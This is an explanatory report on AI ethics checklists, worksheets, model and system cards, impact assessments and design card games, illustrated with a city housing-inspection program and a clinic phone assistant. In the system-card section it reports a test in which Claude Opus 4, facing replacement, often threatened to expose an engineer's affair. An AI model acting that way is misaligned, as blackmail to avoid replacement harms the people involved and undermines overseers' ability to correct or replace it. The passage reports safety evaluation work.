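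AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI* advises organisations to have the list filled in by a mixed team that includes developers, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. The suggested team doesn't include people affected by the system, although AI HLEG encourages organisations to involve outside stakeholders.

ALTAI covers more topics than Deon, which has no items on the environment or democracy. But ALTAI groups its questions by principle rather than by stage of work, so a team has to work out for itself when each question matters. Madaio and colleagues arranged the fairness checklist by stage because they had found that practitioners felt strongly about fitting a checklist to their existing work.

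The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has not made ALTAI compulsory. *Recital 27*, in the law's introductory text, refers to the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". The Act has its own binding rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 95*, public authorities must also encourage voluntary codes of conduct. Those codes may include the EU's ethics guidelines, according to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government page from 2026.

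An organisation can therefore use ALTAI to look for problems or to help write a voluntary code, but not to prove that it has obeyed the law. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes the expert group's earlier warning that completing the 2019 trial version of the list "is not evidence of legal compliance".

### Do checklists encourage box-ticking?

People can complete a checklist without thinking seriously about ethics. Madaio and colleagues (2020) also pointed out that most AI ethics checklists use yes-or-no questions, which can make a difficult decision look like simple compliance. A yes-or-no question works for checking whether a surgeon has scrubbed, but not whether a loan model is fair, because reasonable people disagree about what fairness means.

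For example, Deon's item on fairness across groups covers only whether the team has tested for differences, so the bank could tick the box whatever the test found. Someone who saw the tick would learn nothing about the gap in approval rates or the argument over whether that gap matters more than the gap in true positive rates.

Other items can conflict. One of Deon's questions is about limiting the personal information a team collects, and the next is about making it possible to test for bias, for example by collecting data on race or gender. A team could tick both boxes without discussing how to balance privacy against detecting discrimination.

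Checklist designers reply that the items are meant to start such discussions. DrivenData describes most of its items as prompts to discuss or consider something, but only five of the 21 are about whether the team has done so. The other 16 are about whether the team has taken some other action or has a plan in place, and all 21 can be answered yes or no. The Microsoft checklist is closer to what the designers describe, because its items are instructions to define, examine and revise things, and the team chooses the fairness criteria.

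The designers also argue that a checklist can protect an employee who wants to raise a concern. Suppose a junior developer thinks a loan model treats one group badly, but knows that saying so could delay the launch. If fairness is already on the meeting agenda, she can raise the problem as part of her job. One participant in the 2020 study wanted to give everybody a "big red button" they could press without looking like troublemakers.

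Some evidence from outside AI ethics supports this. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. A participant also described how checks on whether disabled people can use software gradually gained force. At first, teams released products despite accessibility problems, but later they would delay a release to fix them.

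There is much less evidence for AI ethics checklists. In the 2020 study, several participants worried about box-ticking and others hoped that a checklist would help them speak up, but nobody had tested either idea. The 2024 study gives one example of a useful discussion. The healthcare manager said that talking about race and gender early in a project saved time later. When someone asked why the model included those traits, the team could point back to its earlier reasoning that it needed them to measure unequal effects.

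The same manager thought the list only worked for people acting in good faith, and that people would treat it as "busywork" if a compliance officer imposed it on every project. DrivenData likewise says its items are for "good-faith actors". This is a serious limitation, because a company that only wants to look responsible can complete the same list as one that wants to find problems.

Madaio and colleagues don't report any case of an employee using a checklist to stop or change an AI system. Their participants were unsure who could stop a launch, which suggests one reason why using one this way might be difficult. A checklist can give a junior developer a reason to raise a concern, but someone with authority still has to act on it.

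Fixing one weakness of a checklist can make another worse. Open-ended items leave room for disagreement but make it hard to know when a team has done enough. Having an expert approve the answers, as the product manager suggested, would make careless answers less likely to pass, but it could also lead teams to write whatever they expect the expert to approve.

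## What do worksheets, guidebooks and documentation templates ask people to write?

Worksheets and documentation templates require written answers, while a team can complete a checklist with ticks. A worksheet is a form with questions and spaces for answers. A guidebook explains a subject chapter by chapter, often with worksheets attached. A documentation template is a fixed set of headings under which a team describes a dataset, model or system for others.

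People fill in these documents to think a problem through, score a risk or inform outsiders. Notes for thinking can be rough and include doubts, but a public document has to make sense to readers who don't know the team. Many documents serve more than one of these purposes, which can conflict. For example, a team that expects to publish its notes may leave out its most serious worries.

Cities already use data to plan housing inspections. New York has about one million properties and limited staff, so it uses data on past fires and building traits to help choose which buildings to inspect for fire risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cities are using data to make decisions more than ever* (2018). Suppose a smaller city wants to buy a program that ranks apartment buildings by how likely they are to have serious safety violations. The program was trained on ten years of the city's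 complaints and inspection reports.

### Scoring a risk with the Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit

The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit is for officials who have to judge a program like this one. In *Our Algorithms are Biased*, co-creator McKinney (2019) explains that it began as a long, clunky document, which its makers shortened and colour-coded. Officials first read background on terms such as "black box", a system whose workings people can't see. They then use a worksheet to assess the risks and a separate part of the toolkit to choose ways of reducing them. *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit*, an OECD page on public-sector innovation, notes that the makers assume users understand their data and know the basics of algorithms.

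The toolkit groups the risks into seven categories. One of them, accountability, covers who or what makes a decision, whether anyone can explain it and whether there is a review process. The table takes some of the toolkit's questions, as described in Route Fifty's *Is that algorithm safe to use?* (2018) and its earlier article, and applies them to the inspection program. The last column gives the likely effect of each answer.

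| What officials consider | Answer for the inspection program | Effect on the risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| How many residents it affects | Everyone who rents an apartment in the city | Raises it |
| How and when the city collected the data | Over ten years, during which the housing code and the department's management changed | Raises it |
| Whether it decides or advises | It ranks buildings, and a supervisor assigns the inspectors | Keeps it below that of an automatic decision |
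| Whether anyone can explain a result | The vendor can list the main factors but not how they combine | Raises it |
| Whether the city can audit it | The vendor keeps the code secret | Raises it |
| Whether there is a review process | Landlords can appeal a fine, but tenants can't challenge a low ranking | Raises it |

The toolkit describes what low-, medium- and high-risk historical data look like. Andrew Nicklin, one of its makers, told Route Fifty that an old dataset that has survived several cultural and organisational changes could carry a high risk of historical bias.

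Inspection records can also mislead because inspectors only find violations where they look. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 buildings, and 20% of the buildings in each have a serious violation. If the city inspected 50 typical buildings in one and 10 in the other, it would record about ten violations in the first and two in the second. A program that learned from those totals would rate the first neighbourhood as five times as dangerous and send more inspectors there. They would find more violations, which would seem to confirm the program's rating.

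The ratings lead to mitigations. A project might need a large review board or a program to monitor its performance, and some projects may be too risky to carry out at all. For the inspection program, monitoring could include visiting some buildings at random, whatever their rank. This would take some of the inspectors' time, but it would show the city how many violations the ranking misses. Because the code is secret, the city could make auditors' access to it a condition of the contract.

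Officials still need judgement to use the ratings well. The inspection program gets a lower rating because it is only advisory, but if the department has time to visit just the top 50 buildings, the ranking practically determines which buildings get inspected. A high rating also doesn't mean the city should keep its current method. If inspectors now only respond to complaints, tenants who are afraid to complain already get fewer visits. The fairest comparison would be to answer the same questions about that method.

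In Government Technology's *Anti-Bias Toolkit Offers Government a Closer Look at Automated Decision-Making*, Nicklin said the makers hoped the toolkit would be "a place to start a conversation". At a conference in September 2018, New York City tried it on the automation behind its teacher evaluations, and other local governments tried it on programs that assess whether a child is at risk of abuse or neglect. By February 2019, according to McKinney, a large mid-Atlantic city planned to use it on a housing project and a public health project, and two other cities had copied it to structure their own work. She doesn't name the cities or report any results, and the toolkit's entry in the OECD catalogue lists no use cases.

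National governments have made similar materials. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* combines a guide to risk assessment with a set of critical questions about a specific AI system. It builds on the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on managing risk, and encourages teams to use their existing oversight procedures.

### Thinking through harms with Microsoft's worksheets

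A risk score is useful only if somebody has identified the right risks, and Microsoft's Harms Modeling is mainly for identifying them. A team writes down what a product is for and whom it could affect, then works through categories of harm and describes how each could happen. The table gives Microsoft's four categories, with possible entries for the inspection program.

| Category | Types of harm | Possible entry |
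|---|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Physical, emotional or psychological | A building with faulty wiring ranks low, and nobody inspects it before a fire |
| Denial of consequential services | Lost opportunities, economic loss | The city closes an unsafe building, and its tenants can't afford to live elsewhere |
| Infringement on human rights | Loss of dignity, liberty or privacy; environmental damage | Officials enter the homes of poor tenants far more often than those of rich ones |
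| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Manipulation, social detriment | Tenants decide that complaining is useless and stop trusting the city |

The team then rates each harm by its severity, scale (how many people it could affect), probability and frequency. A fatal fire would be extremely severe but rare, while repeated visits to the same tenants would be less severe but frequent and widespread. Combining the ratings into one number would hide this difference, but keeping them separate leaves the team to decide which harm to deal with first.

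The categories help people look beyond the most obvious failure. An engineer may think of a missed violation, but not of what happens to tenants after a correct prediction leads to their building's closure. The ratings are much less reliable, because a team planning a new product usually has no data on how often a harm will occur. As noted earlier, Harms Modeling also gives little help with reaching the people who might know.

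The HAX (human-AI experience) Workbook, also from Microsoft, is narrower. It helps a team apply 18 guidelines for how an AI product should behave towards its users. Saleema Amershi and colleagues published the guidelines in 2019, after 49 design practitioners had tried them on 20 popular products. One guideline is to make clear why the system did what it did, and another is to make it easy for users to correct its mistakes.

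With the workbook, the team picks the guidelines that matter for its product, describes how each one would help users, estimates the work involved, sets priorities and tracks progress. For the inspection program, a designer might write that inspectors would trust the ranking more if they could see the reasons for it, such as "14 complaints, no visit since 2016". An engineer would add that the program needs to store those reasons, and a product manager would decide whether to include the feature in the first release.

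The workbook gives people with different jobs one place to record a decision. But it is about users, who in this case are inspectors. A team could follow every guideline and still produce a ranking that inspectors like and understand but that overlooks tenants who never complain.

### Google's guidebook and its readers

Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, first published in 2019, has more instructional material than either Microsoft resource. Its chapters cover users' needs, data, users' expectations of a system, explanations and trust, feedback, and errors. Worksheets help a product team apply each chapter to its own work.

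In one exercise, the team would write down and weigh the consequences of two kinds of mistake. An inspector wastes an afternoon if the inspection program ranks a safe building too high, but a family goes on living with faulty wiring if it ranks a dangerous building too low. The team would probably accept many wasted visits if that meant missing fewer dangerous buildings. An engineer who just trained the model to be as accurate as possible would be treating the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

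For their 2023 paper, *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Nur Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 practitioners, including designers and product managers, about their use of the guidebook. They used it to solve design problems, but also to teach themselves about AI, write internal guides for their companies and communicate with colleagues in other jobs. For example, a designer might use Google's chapter on errors to help persuade an engineer that errors need more attention.

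The practitioners also wanted more help at the start of a project, when a team is deciding which problem to solve and whether AI suits it. The guidebook does cover this, so a chapter on a topic may not be enough to help a team make a real decision. Interviews can't show how many product teams use the guidebook or whether it improves their products. Several of the researchers also worked at Google.

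### Model Cards: informing people outside the team

Worksheets and guidebooks mostly help people inside an organisation, while Model Cards are designed to inform people outside it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposes a short document to accompany a trained model. The document's intended readers include developers who might build the model into a product, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, policymakers and people affected by its predictions.

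The template has nine headings. The table shows what the vendor of the inspection program might write under each.

| Heading | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and which version this is |
| Intended use | Ranking apartment buildings for inspection, but not setting fines or insurance prices |
| Factors | Neighbourhood, building age and tenants' main language |
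| Metrics | The share of dangerous buildings that the model ranks too low |
| Evaluation data | 500 buildings that inspectors visited at random |
| Training data | Ten years of complaints and inspection reports |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, separately and in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Tenants who fear eviction may not complain |
| Caveats and recommendations | Test the model again before using it in another city |

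Filling in the template can change what a team does as well as what it discloses. The vendor can't complete the quantitative analyses without testing the model in each neighbourhood. If it hasn't done so, it has to run the tests, leave a visible gap or remove the heading. Writing down the intended use also makes the team decide which uses it won't support before a customer asks for one.

One of the example cards in the 2019 paper describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Breaking down the results by group showed that when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

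But a template can't ensure that people fill it in properly. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers there tended to complete the training details and neglect evaluations and environmental impact. They already have the training details, whereas an evaluation takes more work and may reveal something embarrassing. Teams are therefore more likely to complete the whole card if a manager, customer or regulator will reject one with gaps.

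It is also hard to write one document for all the intended readers. In another study that Bogucka and colleagues cite, non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand than a short version, but the short version made them trust the AI slightly less. Bogucka and colleagues also describe research in which regulators and civil society organisations struggled to use this kind of documentation because its technical details didn't match the decisions they had to make. A tenants' group, for example, would find the number of dangerous buildings the program misses more useful than the name of its training algorithm.

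### What do model and system cards contain now?

Developers of large general-purpose models have expanded the short card into a much longer document. In 2025 and 2026, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published cards with many of their major releases. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, a name that suggests they describe both the model and the rest of the product, including safeguards such as filters. The cards typically report whether a model could help someone make weapons or break into computers, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether it deceives people in tests.

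Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, runs to more than 100 pages. It describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails suggesting a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic could easily have kept that result private, and outsiders probably couldn't have learned of it without the card.

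Companies have also released models without a card or published one late. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after making the model available. A late card can still help researchers, but not customers who have already adopted the model.

The law now limits this freedom. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to publish certain information when they release a new one, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can include all of this in a model card or system card. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but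 they don't have to publish most of it.

The city would learn little from any of this about its housing program. If the vendor built the program on a general-purpose model, that model's system card might cover how it responds to requests for help with a cyberattack, but not how well it ranks apartment buildings, so somebody would still have to document that particular use.

### Impact assessments, long and short

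An impact assessment report covers a particular use of AI, with its expected benefits, its risks and the plans for reducing them. Bogucka and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act calls for this kind of documentation, and describe a use by five components. For the inspection program, these would be:

- **Purpose:** finding dangerous buildings.
- **Deployer:** the city's housing department.
- **Subjects:** tenants and landlords.
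- **Capability:** predicting safety violations.
- **Domain:** housing.

In 2024, Edyta Bogucka and colleagues published a template for such reports. They developed it with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, and based it on the EU AI Act, the US NIST framework and an international standard for managing AI. They used it to write a report on an AI assistant for meetings at a large technology company. Eight practitioners from that company and five compliance experts reviewed the result and thought the template covered the necessary information. They could imagine using it both during design, when a team can still change its plans, and for compliance before launch.

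The reviewers judged a report that the researchers had written. A busy product team would have to write its own, which might be much worse. The template also came from specialists, so it wasn't designed for tenants or other members of the public to read.

The same researchers designed the Impact Assessment Card, a one-page report for a wider audience. The top gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU AI Act. The middle lists the system's benefits, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them, and details of the data and models. The bottom gives ways to report a problem, the responsible organisation's address and any certificates. A QR code links to the full report.

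The researchers designed the card with the help of 12 people in three focus groups: five AI developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public. Each person sketched a card for an imaginary system that used security cameras to find high-crime areas. Participants wanted to check whether a service was safe before paying for it, and to know whom to contact if something went wrong. The researchers combined the best ideas, cut most of the jargon and kept phrases to about 11 words. The text of an early version suited readers aged 16 or 17, so it was still too difficult for some adults.

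They tested a later version online with 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Each participant considered two systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a licence plate detector, using a card for one and a full report for the other. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee to recommend the system or advise against it. Members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system to thank them or ask them to remove it.

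All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. They also preferred it to the report, especially the members of the public. This is good evidence that the card helps people find information and use it in an argument. But the report was long, so much of the benefit may have come from the card's brevity rather than its layout. The study also measured how well people argued from the information they had, and a clear card could make a misleading assessment more persuasive. If the city's list of risks omitted the tenants who don't complain, a reader of its card would have no reason to think of them.

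### When a language model suggests the harms

Any of these documents can fail if the people filling it in overlook an important harm. Some newer worksheets use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make suggestions. Zijie Wang and colleagues presented one called Farsight in 2024. It is for people who build applications by writing prompts, which are instructions to a language model. As someone writes a prompt, Farsight shows news articles about similar uses of AI that have gone wrong. It also generates possible uses of the application, people those uses might affect, and harms those people might suffer. The user can edit these suggestions or add to them.

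Wang and colleagues designed Farsight with 10 people who build such prototypes and tested it with 42. After using Farsight, participants were better at identifying harms on their own. They also found it more useful than existing resources, and said it encouraged them to think about end users and about harms that are less immediate. The improvement without help matters most because it suggests that people learned something instead of just copying Farsight's suggestions. The study doesn't show how long the learning lasts or whether it leads to safer products.

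AI LEGO addresses a different obstacle, which is that the people best placed to notice a harm may not understand the technical plan. To design it, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed four AI developers, two product managers and two designers. They found that developers rarely explained technical choices in a way that helped colleagues question them. Teams shared information in ordinary documents and project software, and understanding it took a lot of extra effort.

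AI LEGO is a web tool that a team uses before building a system:

1. A developer describes the plan in a series of blocks, one for each stage of the AI lifecycle.
2. A designer, product manager or other colleague goes through the blocks with a short checklist for each stage, and marks choices that could cause harm.
3. A language model creates personas, which are fictional people the system might affect, and simulates their views to help the colleague notice further problems.

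For the inspection program, the data block might contain "complaints and inspection reports, last ten years". A product manager could mark the age of the records as a problem. A simulated tenant who speaks little English might then prompt her to ask whether people can complain in other languages.

Wu and colleagues tested AI LEGO with 18 practitioners in six teams and compared it with using Google Docs and Harms Modeling. With AI LEGO, participants found 195% more harmful design choices on average. The harms were also rated more likely to occur, by a median of 1.25 points on a four-point scale. Participants said that the blocks and personas made the work easier.

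Six teams is a small sample. AI LEGO also differs from the older method in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the language model, the blocks or the checklists. A longer list of harms isn't always better, since a team still has to decide which ones to spend time on.

The clearest advantage of a language model is that it can suggest dozens of affected people in a minute, including some whom a small team with similar backgrounds would have missed. It also gives people something to react to, which is easier than starting with an empty worksheet. This could particularly help small firms that can't afford an ethics specialist.

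If the model writes the entries and the team only approves them, the city gets a complete worksheet from people who may not have done any of the thinking it was meant to encourage. Teams can reduce this risk by writing their own list before they see the model's suggestions. Editing a long list of plausible harms may also make people think that nothing is missing.

A simulated tenant also has no experience of the city's buildings. The language model can generate the concern that some tenants are afraid to complain, because people have often written about this. But only a real tenant could explain that everyone in her building stopped calling the city after the landlord evicted a neighbour who had called. The building's clean record would then be a warning sign that the program has learned to treat as evidence of safety.

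The city has to talk to tenants to get this kind of information. Data & Society (2026) offers city agencies a guide to involving communities in impact assessments. It covers how to identify the groups a system may affect, plan contact with them and turn what they say into findings the agency can act on. It also helps agencies explore alternatives to the system. For the inspection program, tenants might suggest a way to report violations anonymously, which could help the city find dangerous buildings whether or not it buys the program.

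## How do card decks, games and group activities work?

Most card decks, games and group activities need several people to talk to each other, whereas one employee can fill in a worksheet alone. They involve less paperwork than other kinds of toolkit and depend more on who takes part.

Suppose a company is developing a phone assistant for medical clinics that answers calls, asks about symptoms and decides who gets an appointment that day. The product manager wants the team to discuss what could go wrong.

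### Why do designers use cards?

Cards break a large subject into pieces that people can discuss in five minutes. A team may not know where to start with "Is our phone assistant ethical?" but can discuss "Who can't use it?" *155 card-based design tools* (Roy, 2019), which summarises a review by Roy and James Warren, gives other reasons why cards work: people can shuffle and combine them, absorb the information quickly, and point to the same card when they disagree. People can also sort or rank cards, as *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) notes, which turns a vague argument about priorities into a visible order.

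Cards can also give everyone a turn to speak. If each participant has to read a card aloud and respond to it, a junior tester gets to speak even when a manager would otherwise dominate the discussion. Drawing cards at random stops the most senior person from choosing every topic.

Some users told the makers of decks that they couldn't work out how to use the cards, or that individual cards had too much or too little on them. Roy points out that almost all the evidence that cards are useful comes from the people who made them.

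In *What is in the Cards*, Hsieh, Halperin and colleagues (2023) sorted 161 card decks from 1952 to 2020 by the kind of design knowledge they contain. They started with 42 decks and a workshop of four experienced designers, then revised the categories as they worked through the rest. A deck can belong to more than one category.

| Kind of knowledge | Decks | What the cards offer |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and domains | 74 | Facts about a technology, industry or setting, such as AI or the home |
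| Values in practice | 60 | Prompts to consider the values a design promotes |
| Methods and tooling | 33 | Instructions for design and research methods |
| Creative inspiration | 32 | Pictures or provocations to spark ideas |
| Human insights | 31 | Findings about behaviour and psychology |
| Problem definition | 20 | Information for framing a problem, such as water shortages |
| Team building | 14 | Advice on working together |

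Values have become a more common subject, and half of the decks from 2016 to 2020 deal with them. But 130 of the 161 decks help people come up with ideas, while only 23 help them evaluate a design and three help them turn a prototype into a finished product. The shortage of decks for these later stages matters for AI because many problems appear late. The clinic team could find many cards to help it imagine a phone assistant, but few to help it decide what to do when callers start hanging up. One of the evaluation decks is called AI Ethics Cards, but 33A made it, and it isn't IDEO's deck of the same name.

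Hsieh and colleagues also surveyed 103 designers, nearly all in Taiwan. Eighteen had used design cards at work, 44 had only heard of them and 41 hadn't heard of them. Most of the 44 said the cards didn't fit their work. Others mentioned the time or money needed, or said their company didn't customarily use them. The survey covered design cards in general, so it can't show how many people use cards about AI ethics.

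### IDEO's AI Ethics Cards

IDEO's deck began with a conversation in a bar. Sampson and Chapman (2019), in *AI Needs an Ethical Compass. This Tool Can Help*, write that a design researcher, a business designer and a data scientist were starting a project for a company that insures doctors against claims by patients. The aim was to learn from past incidents and make patients safer, but the three began to wonder whether the insurer might use the results to raise doctors' premiums. Doctors might then stop reporting mistakes, which would make patients less safe.

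IDEO then interviewed its own teams, its clients and members of the public about where intelligent systems had gone wrong. The resulting deck has four principles, which the clinic team might apply like this:

- "Data is not truth." Records of past calls leave out people who gave up before anyone answered.
- "Don't presume the desirability of AI." The clinic may simply need another receptionist.
- "Respect privacy and the collective good." The team should think about how callers would feel about other uses of their recordings, even legal ones.
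- "Unintended consequences of AI are opportunities for design." If callers learn to exaggerate their symptoms to get an appointment, the team should redesign the questions.

The last principle is useful for small surprises but too optimistic for serious ones. If a patient has a heart attack after the assistant offers him an appointment next Thursday, that is a serious harm as well as a starting point for the next version.

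The deck's ten activities are meant to start conversations throughout a project. IDEO also gives teams a "Pause flag", which any member can raise "at any point if a concept or feature does not feel human-centered". A participant in the study of fairness checklists wanted something similar, a "big red button". People often notice that something is wrong before they can explain it, and the flag lets them object without a finished argument.

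But raising the flag only starts a discussion. IDEO reassures users that a colleague is probably having similar thoughts and that talking will "help align the team". Wong and colleagues point out that this assumes the team can agree. Someone who still objects after everyone else has agreed may feel pressure to keep quiet.

### A round of Judgment Call

In Microsoft's Judgment Call, players write fictional product reviews, like those in an app store. The game draws on value sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, and on design fiction, which uses invented stories to explore possible products. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) divides the game into four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each. One player usually acts as facilitator.

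1. **Identify stakeholders.** The clinic team lists patients, relatives who call for them, receptionists and doctors. It also lists people the assistant would exclude, such as those who can't speak on the phone.
2. **Write reviews.** Each player gets a stakeholder, one of Microsoft's principles for AI and a rating from one to five stars. The player imagines the product's features, then an experience that this person might have with them, and writes a review to match the cards.
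3. **Identify problems.** The players read out their reviews and look for the most serious or most frequent concerns.
4. **Find solutions.** They suggest changes to the product or to company policy, and choose the best one.

Four players might produce these reviews:

| Stakeholder | Principle | Stars | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a strong accent | Fairness | 1 | "I said 'chest' four times. It booked me in for a chest infection next week." |
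| Daughter calling for her father | Privacy and security | 2 | "It read out his medication before checking who I was, then wouldn't let me speak to a person." |
| Receptionist | Accountability | 3 | "Mornings are quieter. But patients blame me for its decisions, and I can't change them." |
| Doctor | Reliability and safety | 5 | "Every patient it flagged as urgent really was urgent." |

In both the second and third reviews, nobody at the clinic can step in when the assistant gets something wrong. Questioning the five-star review is also useful, because the doctor sees only the callers the assistant flagged and can't know about urgent cases it missed, such as the one in the first review.

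The team might decide that callers can ask for a receptionist at any time, and that receptionists can change any booking. An engineer would probably object that this reduces the savings the company has promised clinics. The players would then discuss a choice between cost and safety.

The random rating is the cleverest part of the game. An employee who gets one star has to criticise the product, even if it was her manager's idea, and can say the card required it. A player who dislikes the product may have to imagine someone who loves it. But the reviews are still guesses, and an engineer with no accent or chronic illness may write a convincing one that doesn't match any actual patient's experience.

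The Tarot Cards of Tech, from the design firm Artefact, are looser and more theatrical. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes them as speculative prompts for anticipating unintended consequences. A player turns over a card, such as The Scandal or The Big Bad Wolf, and the group discusses the question on it. The Scandal is about the worst headline the product could cause, which for the phone assistant might be "Clinic's robot told dying man to call back on Monday".

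A team can start using these cards in a minute, without assigning roles or writing anything. But the cards have no equivalent of Judgment Call's last two stages, in which players choose a problem and look for a solution, so a facilitator who wants decisions has to add those steps.

### A Consequence Scanning session

Consequence Scanning, from the nonprofit Doteveryone, gives more attention to what happens after the discussion. The product manager would invite people who know the technology, the business and the users. They would then work through three questions:

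1. What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature?
2. Which positive consequences do we want to focus on?
3. Which consequences do we want to mitigate?

For the first question, everyone writes down consequences, and the group puts similar ones together. An intended consequence of the phone assistant is shorter waiting times, while an unintended one might be that worried patients go straight to the emergency department because they don't want to talk to a machine.

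The group then sorts the consequences by how much control it has over them. It can act on those within its control, try to influence those that depend on other people, and monitor the rest. The table shows how the clinic team might do this.

| Consequence | Group | Next step | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misunderstands some accents | Act | Test it with a wider range of speakers before launch | Lead engineer |
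| Clinics dismiss their receptionists | Influence | Advise clinics to keep someone available for difficult calls | Sales manager |
| Callers exaggerate their symptoms | Monitor | Compare callers' answers with doctors' notes every month | Data scientist |

Teams are more likely to follow up on tasks that have names and dates attached, especially if the manager adds them to the team's ordinary list of work. Doteveryone designed the activity for teams to repeat, for example when they first plan a product and again when they add a feature. A team can start its next session by checking whether anyone did the previous tasks.

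Sorting can also give a team an excuse to avoid a problem. The clinic team put the receptionists' jobs under "influence" because the clinics decide whom to employ. But the company has much more control than that if it advertises the assistant as a way to cut staff. The sales manager is also a poor choice to deal with the problem, because their income may depend on the advertisement. Someone in the group has to be willing to point this out.

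Kat Zhou's Design Ethically has similar exercises, and she advises teams to brainstorm with people who think differently and all feel able to speak. In Layers of Effect, a team lists a product's intended main effects, then adds secondary effects, and finally looks for effects that nobody planned. In Dichotomy Mapping, the team imagines how each helpful feature could also do harm. For example, the phone assistant might remember previous calls so that patients don't have to repeat themselves, but at a clinic that shares its records with insurers, that memory could reveal an illness the patient wanted to keep private.

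### Who decides in a Community Jury?

Microsoft's Community Jury brings in outsiders, whereas all the activities so far can take place without any patients present. It is based on the citizens' jury, in which a group of ordinary people learn about a public issue, discuss it and make recommendations.

The jurors should be people whom the technology would affect directly or indirectly, and should represent the community where the company plans to use it. For the phone assistant, they might include older patients, carers, people who speak little English and receptionists. A session usually lasts two or three hours:

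1. The product team explains the assistant's purpose, its possible uses, and its likely benefits and harms.
2. The jurors ask questions and discuss the main issues in more depth.
3. They work on solutions with the product team or give their opinions in a survey.
4. A moderator writes a report on their concerns and recommendations for the team.

Like the tenants in the housing example, the jurors know things that the team can only guess at. But the company controls much of what the jurors hear. Organisers of citizens' juries often invite experts who disagree, while in Microsoft's version the main witnesses are the people building the product. The company could improve the session by inviting a doctor who opposes automated triage (sorting patients by urgency). Microsoft recommends a "neutral" user researcher as moderator, but Wong and colleagues remark that it doesn't explain what neutral means.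 A researcher employed by the company may find it hard to write a report that recommends cancelling the product.

The word "jury" is also misleading, because the team doesn't have to act on the report. A court has to take account of a jury's verdict, but the company could launch the assistant unchanged. It could give the jurors more influence by promising in advance to publish their report with a reply to each recommendation. A stronger promise would be to delay the launch if most jurors thought the assistant was unsafe.

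### Testing cards that pair values with harms

The AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit is for designers who are still deciding what an AI product should do. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition*, present its three parts:

- A library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast, detect and generate, with examples.
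- Twenty-four Value–Harm Cards. Fourteen cover values that a design should promote, and ten cover values that it should protect from harm.
- A Value–Tension Map, where designers put two cards on the axes of a chart and place their product ideas between them.

The researchers first showed videos of an early version to 30 designers with experience of AI products. On average, the designers rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 and their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Most were reluctant to switch from their usual software to a separate website, and 21 objected to using sliders to score a concept on each value. One couldn't see the difference between a 5 and a 6 on trust. The ratings reflect first impressions, since none of the designers had used the toolkit to design anything.

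The researchers removed the sliders, added the map and moved the toolkit to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers use. Twelve other designers then spent about 45 minutes each using it to plan a product that would either support students or help city residents feel connected.

This time the researchers could see designs change. One designer had planned a feature that would automatically suggest breaks to students when it detected stress. After putting the autonomy card next to another, the designer realised that the feature took a choice away from the students, and restructured the whole concept. Another designer had given every resident a personalised neighbourhood feed. While using the map, the designer began to wonder whether people who saw different neighbourhoods were really living together, and added a shared feed, the same for everyone. Eleven of the twelve designers came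 up with specific features only after using the cards.

Designers who found cards about harm in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major changes to their concepts, compared with 1.84 for those who found them later. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues take this as a sign that timing matters. But the designers moved through the toolkit as they liked, so the more reflective ones may have picked up those cards sooner. Designers who found the cards early also had more time left to make changes. The averages are odd too, because no group of 12 or fewer people who each make a whole number of changes can average exactly 3.26 or 1.84. The researchers may have counted in some other way.

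The study had no comparison group working without the toolkit, and designers often revise early ideas anyway. The instructions also encouraged reflection. The student brief, for example, included an instruction to think about values such as autonomy, empathy and well-being. The study is good evidence that designers can use the cards to rethink an idea, but it doesn't show how much of the rethinking the cards caused or whether the new ideas would have made better products.

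### Judgment Call with AI players

Group games need a good facilitator and players with different points of view, and a university class may have neither. Seo and colleagues tried to solve both problems by adding language models to Judgment Call. An AI facilitator keeps time, summarises ideas and decides whose turn it is. Three AI players act as students with different approaches to ethics. One studies social welfare and cares most about people who might be left out, another studies philosophy and emphasises duties, and the third is an engineer who looks for practical solutions.

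The researchers tested the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 45 science and engineering students. Each group of three students played with the three AI players and discussed a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees. The students rated their own ethical awareness and reasoning before and after the game by responding to statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions".

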